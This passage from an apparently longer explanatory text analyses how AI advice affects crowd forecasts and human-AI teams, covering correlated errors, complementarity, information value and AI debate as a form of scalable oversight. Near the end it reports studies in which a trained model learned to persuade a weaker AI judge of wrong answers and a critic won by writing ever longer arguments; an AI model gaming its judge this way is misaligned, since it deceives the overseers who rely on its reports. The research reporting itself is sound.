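The best weight for that person is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which cuts the error from 4 to 0.8. Without the AI, the mean of the 100 estimates has an error of 4/100 = 0.04. If everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.8, the error of the mean is

0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4/100 = 0.64 + 0.0016

or about 0.64, which is 16 times as large. Averaging still cancels most of the people's own errors, but all 100 estimates now contain the same share of the AI's error.

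| Weight each person gives the AI | Error of one person | Error of the crowd's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.040 |
| 0.04 | 3.69 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.260 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.642 |

The best weight for the crowd to give the AI is about 0.04, and any weight above 0.08 makes the crowd's mean less accurate. People may follow an AI less than they should. Participants in the experiment in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Here that would be 0.2, which still raises the crowd's error by more than half.

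At a weight of 0.8, this AI improves the mean of a group with fewer than six members and worsens the mean of a larger group. If each member of a crowd of 100 used the AI in the way that was individually best, the crowd would benefit only if the AI's error were about 0.04 or less, which would make the AI roughly as accurate as the whole crowd.

### When people already share errors

Real crowds are less accurate than this one because their members tend to be wrong on the same questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that three forecasters from the Good Judgment Project were all wrong on the same question 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would be. Pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than forecasters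 with different training.

Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors in the worked example. The mean of the crowd's unassisted estimates then has an error of 4r + 4(1 − r)/100. The AI's error is still independent of the crowd's errors, so each person's best weight on the AI is still 0.8.

| Correlation between people | Crowd's error without AI | Crowd's error at weight 0.8 | Best weight for the crowd |
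|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 2.42 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The AI harms the crowd when the correlation is below about 0.16 and helps when it is higher. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which includes both cases, so an organiser can't assume either result.

The AI helps less if it makes the same mistakes as people. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 between any two people and between each person and the AI. Each person's best weight on the AI rises to 0.89, but the crowd's error falls from 1.23 to only 0.93.

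### Votes and crowd size

The same problem affects votes. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found that AI advice made people's choices more accurate but also more alike. It reduced "unique human knowledge", their term for what people know and the AI does not. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

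Advice from one AI can make a small crowd's majority vote more accurate but a large crowd's less accurate. Suppose each person is right 70 percent of the time without advice, 90 percent after correct advice and 40 percent after wrong advice. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, its advice raises each person's accuracy from 70 to 85 percent. The accuracy of a majority vote rises from 78 to 91 percent with three people, but falls from nearly 100 percent to about 90 with 101 people. The larger crowd was almost always right without advice, so correct advice adds little, while wrong advice usually leaves most of its members wrong.

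*Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta, 2022) reached the same conclusion with a theoretical model and proposed withholding more advice as the crowd grows. In its experiment on classifying images, adjusting the advice to crowd size reduced the harm from wrong advice and made the crowd more accurate.

People who see earlier judgments as well as the AI's verdict may add no information of their own. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, modelled users who judge in turn whether a news story is true and who all see the same AI verdict. If the AI is at least as accurate as one user's own impression, a rational first user follows the AI whatever she thinks. The second user therefore learns nothing new from her judgment and follows the AI too. If each user alone is right 70 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of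 the time, the crowd is right 80 percent of the time however large it grows. A majority of just 11 independent users would be right 92 percent of the time. Anyone who sees thousands of users agree could easily mistake their judgments for independent ones.

Real users were less deferential in the experimental data that Lu and colleagues used to calibrate the model. The average user gave the AI less weight than her own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six earlier users. A minority trusted the AI enough to follow it immediately.

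### Experiments with AI advice

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with language models, run in November 2023. The 991 participants forecast six quantities, including a stock index, migrant arrivals in Europe and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

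Individual errors were 24 percent lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28 percent lower with the biased one. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the crowd's accuracy using each group's median forecast on every question. The Bitcoin question strongly affected the results, possibly because some people confused the network's computing power with Bitcoin's price.

| Error | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
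|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the assistants harmed the crowd by reducing diversity. But when they excluded the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant reduced individual error by 29 percent and nearly doubled the error of the group's median. This matches the pattern in the worked example, although they decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

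The study had many participants but only six questions, which are too few to measure the effect of errors shared by everyone who uses the AI. If an AI overestimates migrant arrivals, asking another thousand of its users the same question doesn't show how often it overestimates. The control group also had an AI, so the study does not compare assisted crowds with unassisted ones.

*Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. This experiment has the same limitation, since forecasts of a single stock can't establish whether ChatGPT usually makes managers too optimistic.

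AI advice improved group judgments in a study of cancer diagnosis. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical trainees to classify lung scans as benign or malignant. They randomly assigned trainees to receive AI help during a training workshop, while diagnosing 30 new scans, during both or not at all. They calculated how every possible committee of three trainees within each condition would have voted.

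| AI help | One trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Trainees shared many errors even without AI. When one of them got a scan wrong, an average of 47 of the other 83 did too, compared with about 27 if errors had fallen evenly across the scans. With AI help during diagnosis, the average was 26, compared with about 20 if errors had fallen evenly. The AI therefore corrected many of the trainees' common mistakes. AI help during training alone made committees more accurate, but widened the gap between them and committees with independent errors from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points.

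The trainees were also selective about when they agreed with the AI. Those with AI help only during diagnosis disagreed with it on 67 percent of the judgments it got wrong and 23 percent of those it got right. In the worked example, by contrast, people give the AI the same weight whether it is right or wrong. Selective use makes the AI's errors less likely to spread through the group.

These results may not hold for large crowds. In both worked examples, advice that harms a large crowd helps a group of three. The AI also misclassified only five of the 30 scans, so the study provides little evidence about how the AI's mistakes affect a committee.

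### Have AI errors reached human forecasters?

Spiro looked for AI influence in the crowd forecasts on Metaculus. The study used 179 questions already open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared each question's crowd forecast from before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023. If forecasters had begun to rely on language models, the crowd should have moved towards the models' forecasts.

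The crowd did move that way, with a correlation of 0.20. But both people and models tend to be closer to the truth when they have more information, so Spiro also controlled for movement towards the eventual outcome. The remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. For each percentage point between the crowd's old forecast and the models', the crowd moved 0.023 points towards the models, with a 95 percent interval from −0.027 to 0.073.

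This is weak evidence that AI had no influence. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. The site's median would also hide copying by a minority. ChatGPT had been available for only about two months by February 2023, and Spiro measured influence with later models, such as GPT-4o, that nobody could have consulted then.

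Spiro also compared average errors in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated the chance of events in much the same areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, though the change was not statistically significant. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, AI advice would reinforce mistakes that people already make. But the comparison has the same weakness as Spiro's correlations between models, because people and models were scored against the same outcomes. For example, the earlier period had only 16 technology questions, and if unusually few of those events happened, both people and models would appear to have overestimated their chances.

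### Removing the AI's extra weight

The simplest remedy is to collect everyone's forecast before they see the AI's, and add the AI's forecast to the aggregate once. *Beyond AI advice* recommends this kind of independent approach. In the first worked example, it would let the organiser give the AI its best weight of 0.04. However, members would not be able to correct the AI's mistakes, as the medical trainees often did.

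*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, proposes a way to use experts' forecasts from before and after they receive AI advice. It addresses the same problem, that advice useful to each expert can be overrepresented in their average. Experts may also follow the AI too much or too little. The proposed method corrects for this by moving the average of the assisted forecasts towards or away from the average of the initial ones.

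Suppose the crowd's initial average is 100 and the AI's estimate is 110. If people's errors are independent and everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.8, the assisted average is 108. The crowd's best weight is 0.04, so the organiser should move the forecast almost all the way back, to 100.4. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 and everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.2, the assisted average is 102. The best weight is then 0.55, so she should move the forecast further from the initial average, to 105.5.

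The working paper derives its procedure from a simplified model of how experts combine information. In three laboratory experiments, the procedure was at least as accurate as the AI alone, the unassisted crowd and the AI-assisted crowd, and in many cases more accurate. To use it, an organiser needs a good estimate of how much error her experts share, because that determines how far she should move the average.

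*Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* uses people's reactions to advice to decide whose forecasts to keep. The method groups people with similar initial forecasts, shows everyone the same advice, and averages the revised forecasts of the group whose forecasts change least. The rationale is that better-informed people have less to learn from the advice. The method beat the alternatives in several datasets, including one with AI advice.

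Another option is to give members different advice. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) studies crowds whose members choose among different decision aids. Fügener and colleagues recommend personalised AI advice. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, showing different users different AI signals worked more reliably than calling in an expert when agreement was slow to form.

The benefit depends on how different the AIs' errors are. If three AIs with independent errors each advise a third of the crowd in the first example, the crowd's error falls from 0.64 to 0.21. If the AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the average Spiro found between language models, the crowd's error falls only to 0.54. Both are far above the unassisted crowd's error of 0.04.

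### Giving AI to whole groups

A test of AI advice needs to measure users' individual accuracy separately from their accuracy as a group. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) describes a similar test run by Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, using other people's forecasts instead of AI advice. Users who viewed others' forecasts became more accurate individually, but their consensus became less accurate.

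Da and Huang then randomly selected stocks and users and hid the information from those users until they had made a forecast. For ten of the 13 stocks in a pilot, the consensus of these blind forecasts was significantly better than that of the same users' revised forecasts, and for two it was worse. Estimize began hiding the consensus from all users in November 2015. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, the site's consensus beat Wall Street's 64 percent of the time when users couldn't see others' estimates and 57 percent when they could.

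To test an AI, an organiser could randomly divide people into groups, give the AI to everyone in half of the groups, and ask all the groups the same questions. Giving the AI to half the members of each group instead would not measure the effect of everyone using it. In the first example, the crowd's error would be 0.18 if 50 of the 100 people used the AI, but 0.64 if all of them did. Members without the AI might also learn its advice from those who have it.

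The organiser should calculate three scores, shown here for the first example:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each user | 4 − 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Contribution as everyone's advisor | 0.04 − 0.64 | −0.60 |
| Contribution as one extra member | 0.0400 − 0.0393 | 0.0007 |

The last score requires no extra participants, because the organiser can add the AI's forecast to the unassisted groups' forecasts afterwards. If the AI scores low as everyone's advisor but higher as an extra member, that would suggest she should keep the AI but show people its forecast only after they have made their own.

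Measuring diversity is no substitute for scoring the aggregate. In the first example, the AI reduces the diversity term from 3.96 to 0.16 and makes the crowd less accurate. When people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the AI reduces the term from 2.77 to 0.11, yet the crowd becomes more accurate.

The test also needs many questions, because all the groups with the AI share its error on each one. Letting every group use the AI on a random half of the questions would make comparisons more precise, but the effects of using it could carry over to the other half. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, trainees who had AI help on the first 15 scans then got 87.7 percent of the next 15 right without help, compared with 77.8 percent for trainees who never had help. Keeping each group in the same condition throughout avoids this problem but requires more groups.

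## AI advice to a person who makes the decision

Often one person, such as a doctor reading a scan or a manager placing an order, hears the AI's advice and then makes the decision. The group has two members, and the aggregation rule is the person's own judgment. Suppose the person is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no cases without advice and 80 percent with the AI's advice, while the AI alone is right on 85 percent. The advice adds 10 percentage points to the person's accuracy, but the person with advice is still 5 points less accurate than the AI alone.

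The AI's leave-one-out score is 10 points, which is the team's gain over the person alone. The team scores 5 points lower than the AI alone, so it lacks complementarity, which requires it to outperform both the person and the AI. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital needs only the comparison with the person, because it can't use the AI alone. An organisation that is free to automate the decision also needs the comparison with the AI.

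Shapley values are not enough to decide whether to automate a decision, because a person can have a positive value even when the AI would be more accurate without them. Suppose guessing is right 50% of the time, the person alone 70%, the AI alone 85%, and the two together 80%. The AI adds 35 points when it comes first and 10 when it joins the person, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. The person adds 20 points when first and subtracts 5 when joining the AI, so their value is 7.5.

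### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made both comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The same researchers used AI agents to find papers and extract their results for an October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*. The update covers only generative AI, while the earlier experiments mostly used older kinds of AI.

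| Comparison | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI advice helped people on average, but the teams did worse than their better member. The second row for 2026 rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update came with a measurement of the AI alone. The other experiments can show that an AI helped people, but not whether the team did better than the AI would have done alone.

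The comparison with the better member is also slightly biased against teams, because researchers pick the better member after measuring both. Suppose a person, an AI and their team are all right 80 percent of the time, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two solo measurements will average 81.7 percent, so the team will seem 1.7 points worse than its better member on average. The bias disappears when one member is clearly better.

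Results varied widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, teams lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creation tasks was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

It is unclear whether teams are getting better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested an improvement on earlier years. But the 2026 update, based almost entirely on newer studies, again found a loss.

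The design of the experiments may explain some of the losses. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams did somewhat better when people found out whether their decisions had been right, though the evidence was tentative. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also linked explanations from the AI to larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. These findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

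### Who is right when they disagree

In the 2024 analysis, the strongest predictor of complementarity was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The team outperformed both members when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. When it was to classify images of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

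When the person and the AI agree, the team usually gives their shared answer, so its accuracy depends on the cases where only one of them is right. In the opening example, if their errors are independent, both are right in 59.5 percent of cases, only the AI is right in 25.5 percent, and only the person is right in 10.5 percent. Someone who always followed the AI would be right in 71 percent of the cases where only one is right (25.5 out of 36), so the person has to do better than that to beat the AI. The table applies the same calculation to the two real tasks.

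| Task | Person | AI | Team | Disagreements settled correctly | Needed to match the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 70% | 85% | 80% | 57% | 71% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 86% | 61% |

The last two columns are only estimates, because they assume independent errors. They suggest that when people disagreed with the AI about hotel reviews, they were only slightly better than chance at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, while with birds they usually chose correctly.

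The further the AI's accuracy exceeds the person's, the better the person must be at settling disagreements. If the AI in the opening example were right 95 percent of the time, the person would have to settle 89 percent of disagreements correctly just to match it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions for complementarity from the same kind of count. The team beats the AI only if the person corrects more AI mistakes than they introduce by overriding correct answers. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers also found a "dominance trap", in which a large lead for the AI makes people less likely to correct it.

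### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

Developers can choose an AI for the accuracy of the human-AI team instead of the AI's own accuracy. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) traces this idea to Bansal and colleagues, who asked in 2021 whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate. They observed that when an AI gives advice and a person decides, what matters is how well the two perform together.

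The less accurate AI can be the better choice. For example, suppose a person accepts the AI's answer on the half of cases where the AI is confident and decides the other half alone, with 90 percent accuracy.

| | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unsure | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 94% | 86% | 90% | 92% |
| Second AI | 99% | 77% | 88% | 94.5% |

The second AI is less accurate overall, but it makes its mistakes on cases that the person takes over. The first AI's higher accuracy on difficult cases doesn't help, because the person never uses those answers. If the person stopped checking the uncertain cases, the first AI would again be the better choice.

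### Advice the person does not use

A low leave-one-out score can mean that the AI has nothing to add or that the person ignores good advice. The organiser would replace the AI in the first case but train the person or change how the AI presents its advice in the second. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

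Their measure imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each pattern of answers has led to each outcome. Let R(D) be the best average payoff this decision-maker could get from seeing only the person's decisions, D. Let R(D and V) be the best payoff from also seeing the AI's predictions, V. The AI's information value is

R(D and V) − R(D)

Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct, each member is equally accurate on both, and the payoff is the share of correct decisions. An ideal user who saw only the person's answers would be right 70 percent of the time. If the ideal user also saw answers from the 85 percent accurate AI in the opening example, they would follow the AI whenever it disagreed with the person and be right 85 percent of the time. The AI's information value is therefore 15 percentage points, however the person actually uses it.

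| Situation | Team's accuracy | AI's leave-one-out score | AI's information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always gives the person's own answer | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| AI is 85% accurate, and the person ignores it | 70% | 0 | 15 |
| AI is 85% accurate, and the person partly follows it | 80% | 10 | 15 |

The first two AIs have the same leave-one-out score, but only the second could help. The organiser can also replace the person's initial decisions with the team's final ones in the formula. A large value then means the person saw useful advice and did not use it.

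Reversing the roles measures the information value of the person's answers to someone who already has the AI's. Here that value is zero for a yes-or-no decision, because an ideal user would always follow the AI. But if the payoff is the Brier score, the person's answers help the user judge how sure to be of the AI's. When the two agree, the answer has a 93 percent chance of being right, and when they disagree, the AI's has only a 71 percent chance. Using those probabilities lowers the expected squared error from 0.128 to 0.116.

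Guo and colleagues applied the measure to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions held about 65 percent of the possible information value, people's unaided decisions about 15 percent, and their decisions with the AI's help only about 30 percent, so people missed most of what the AI could have contributed. In a test on chest X-rays, radiologists' reports and each of five AI models held information that the other lacked.

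They also tested whether information value predicts which AI will help people more. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. One used two features of each house that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, so it could add more to their own estimates. Its information value was 4.6 percentage points of error, compared with 2.0 for the other.

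The AI with more to add reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points on average, and the other by 5.96. This difference is small, and the 95 percent intervals overlap. The difference was much larger, 6.94 against 5.31, among people who saw a new kind of explanation that highlighted where the AI had information they lacked. If the groups were similar in size, these averages imply that the AI with less to add did slightly better among everyone else. The additional information seems to have helped only when people could tell which parts of the advice were new to them.

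Information value is an upper limit on what an AI can contribute, and the leave-one-out score measures how much of that value a particular person gets. Estimating the limit requires many past decisions with known outcomes, because an algorithm has to learn how the answers relate to the truth.

### Limits on a team's accuracy

In the opening example, the best fixed rule that uses only the two yes-or-no answers is to follow the AI every time, so no such rule can beat the AI. A person can do better only by using other information, such as the details of a case or how confident each member is. Campagner and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that rely only on the members' overall accuracy.

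A person who chooses perfectly between their own answer and the AI's will still be wrong when both answers are wrong. If their errors are independent, the team in the example can be right on at most 95.5 percent of cases. This limit drops to the AI's own 85 percent if the person is also wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, and rises to 100 percent if the two are never wrong on the same case.

Confidence ratings can help a person choose between their own answer and an AI's, but only if the two make different enough errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, analysed rules that combine two members' answers and confidence ratings. In their model, no such rule can beat the better member once the correlation between the members' errors passes a threshold. Members with highly correlated errors tend to disagree only when both are unsure, so their confidence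 ratings are little help in identifying who is right. The limit does not apply to a discussion in which the person and the AI arrive at an answer neither had at first.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a much stricter test of complementarity. It compares the team with the better of the two answers on every case, instead of with the member who is better on average. A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can never pass, because the chosen answer can at best equal the better one. Averaging the two answers can pass when they are estimates of quantities such as prices, where errors can cancel, but not when they are probabilities of yes-or-no events.

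In the opening example, a team that was right 90 percent of the time would fail this test, even though it beat the AI by 5 percentage points. Ferrario suggests that the stricter test may suit high-stakes decisions. That test is more useful as an upper limit than as a pass mark, since only someone who already knew the answers could choose correctly every time.

### A team that beat both members

Complementarity does occur. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each participant managed the stock of three products in a game based on real sales data, trying to order enough to meet demand without paying to store too much. A standard algorithm recommended an order in each period. In one version, a language model reviewed the recommendation and gave the participant its own advice and reasoning. In another, the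 model placed the orders, and the participant could give it guidance every four periods.

| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.376 |
| Language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, advised by the algorithm and guided by a person | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues calculated that people advised by the language model scored 10.2 percent higher than the better of the person alone and the model alone. Removing the model from the best team lowered its score by 0.068, and removing the person lowered it by 0.052. The person contributed only when making the final decision. When people just guided the model, the score was no better than the model's own.

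The participants noticed things that the language model sometimes missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on the way. When the language model did not account for this, it ordered too little, and the participants corrected it. They also adjusted orders after sudden changes in demand and for seasonal products.

The "person alone" in this comparison already had the algorithm's advice, and nobody played without help. The experiment therefore shows that a group of three can beat two of its pairs, which is slightly different from showing that one person and one AI together can beat either alone.

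The average score of people with AI advice can also beat both the AI alone and the average person alone, even if no individual beats both the AI and their own solo score. Suppose the AI scores 0.5, half the people score 0.4 alone, and the other half score 0.6. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but each person only matches the higher of their own solo score and the AI's.

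Baek and colleagues estimated how much individuals gained over the better of their own score and the AI's. The average gain was clear for only one of the three products and could have been zero for the other two.

They also estimated the minimum share of people who benefited from the advice. If 60 percent of people would score below some level by using the better of their own judgment and the AI's, and only 30 percent of advised people score below it, then at least 30 percent must have benefited. Their estimates for the three products were 60, 30 and 36 percent. The two lower figures are weak evidence because they come from the largest gap found between groups of about 20 people, and chance alone often produces a gap of well over 10 points in groups that small.

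### Complementarity as a yardstick

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity should not be the main standard for judging human-AI teams. They make four objections:

- It has no clear theory behind it. Researchers can say that people and AI have different information and abilities, but not how a team turns those differences into better decisions.
- It can be measured only after the outcomes are known, so it doesn't tell a doctor whether to trust the AI about the patient in front of her. Past results may also stop applying when the AI changes or people learn.
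- It compares accuracy only within the team. Two poor decision-makers can achieve complementarity by being slightly less poor together, and a good average can hide worse results for some groups of people.
- It ignores the size and cost of the gain. A team that improves by a tenth of a point after an hour of work passes the same test as one that improves by ten points in a minute.

They also point out that no team can beat a perfect AI, although a person who defers to one would make excellent decisions. They therefore propose treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable, alongside others such as proper validation, trained users and monitoring after the AI is in use.

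The last two objections are strongest against a pass-or-fail test. An organiser can largely answer them by reporting separate accuracy figures for the person, the AI and the team, the time each took, and the results for important subgroups. The second objection applies to every score in this field, since standalone and leave-one-out scores also depend on past outcomes. It is a good reason to keep measuring after an AI is updated, but not a reason to prefer another score.

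The critique does not weaken the case for measuring the AI on its own. Without that measurement, the organisation in the opening example would see a gain of 10 points but would not know that its process was losing 5.

### Debate before a judge

AI systems can also advise a person by arguing with each other. In the proposal "AI safety via debate", two AIs defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI acts as judge. The aim is to let the judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does. The debaters' contribution is the judge's accuracy with the debate minus the judge's accuracy without it.

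How often a debater wins is a different measure and can move in the opposite direction. Suppose a single AI adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. If it persuades the judge in a share a of the first cases and b of the second, then

adviser's win rate = (a + b)/2

judge's accuracy = (a + 1 − b)/2

If an adviser is right half the time, and persuades the judge in 80 percent of cases when it is right and 40 percent when it is wrong, its win rate is 60 percent and the judge is 70 percent accurate. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and those figures rise to 95 and 75 percent, its win rate rises to 85 percent, but the judge's accuracy falls to 60 percent. In a debate between two copies of the same AI, each copy wins half the time on average, whether the judge is always right or always wrong.

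Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this effect in practice. Judges answered questions about short stories they could not read, with advice from language models that could. Judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent.

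Two later experiments also tested human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. The table gives the human judges' accuracy before and after each kind of advice.

| Topic | Debate | Single adviser |
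|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 60% to 88% | 60% to 78% |
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Scientific developments | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

Debate helped people in all three experiments, while a single adviser helped only with the short stories. The large gain on the stories depended on the judges not having access to the text, since the debaters could show them verified quotations. In the study by Carro and colleagues, about half of the judges were chosen to begin with a false belief about the topic. Judges who start at 41.3 percent could gain almost 9 of the 16 points by becoming unsure and guessing. The study had 507 participants, but they were spread across five experiments.

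Debate has been less reliable with AI judges. In the short-story experiment, it raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 percent, still below the 92.5 percent achieved by a language model that could read the whole story and answered directly. That shortfall is acceptable if the organiser cannot tell whether the AI's direct answers are honest, which is the situation debate is meant for.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate gave more accurate judgments than a single advisor on every task, but that advisor argued for the wrong answer half the time, which made it a weak baseline. Compared with a judge who got no advice, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and on other tasks the advantage was small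 or absent. A study that compares debate only with an advisor that often argues for the wrong answer can therefore overstate debate's contribution.

Results are still inconsistent with newer models. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

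In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed and defended a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The researchers then added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly. The critic's leave-one-out score is the change in the judge's score when the critic is added.

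| Debater and judge | Change from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. This explanation is based on only five pairs and needs more testing. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an organiser could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

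Weak judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a process in which two AIs work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge was 6.3 percent more accurate with the cooperative process than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 percent worse with it.

The difference between winning and helping matters most when developers train AIs to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to persuade it of wrong answers, so the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy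 peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the last two figures.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. It won against correct and incorrect solutions alike, so despite its high win rate, it did not help the judge tell them apart. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge.

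## Language models that debate, merge or route answers

In the debates above, a separate judge made the decision, but groups of language models often work without one. The models may discuss a question and vote, another model may merge their answers, or a router may send each question to a single model. These procedures are aggregation rules, as a mean is, but under them a model's contribution depends on its accuracy and also on how often the router picks it and how the other models respond to its text.

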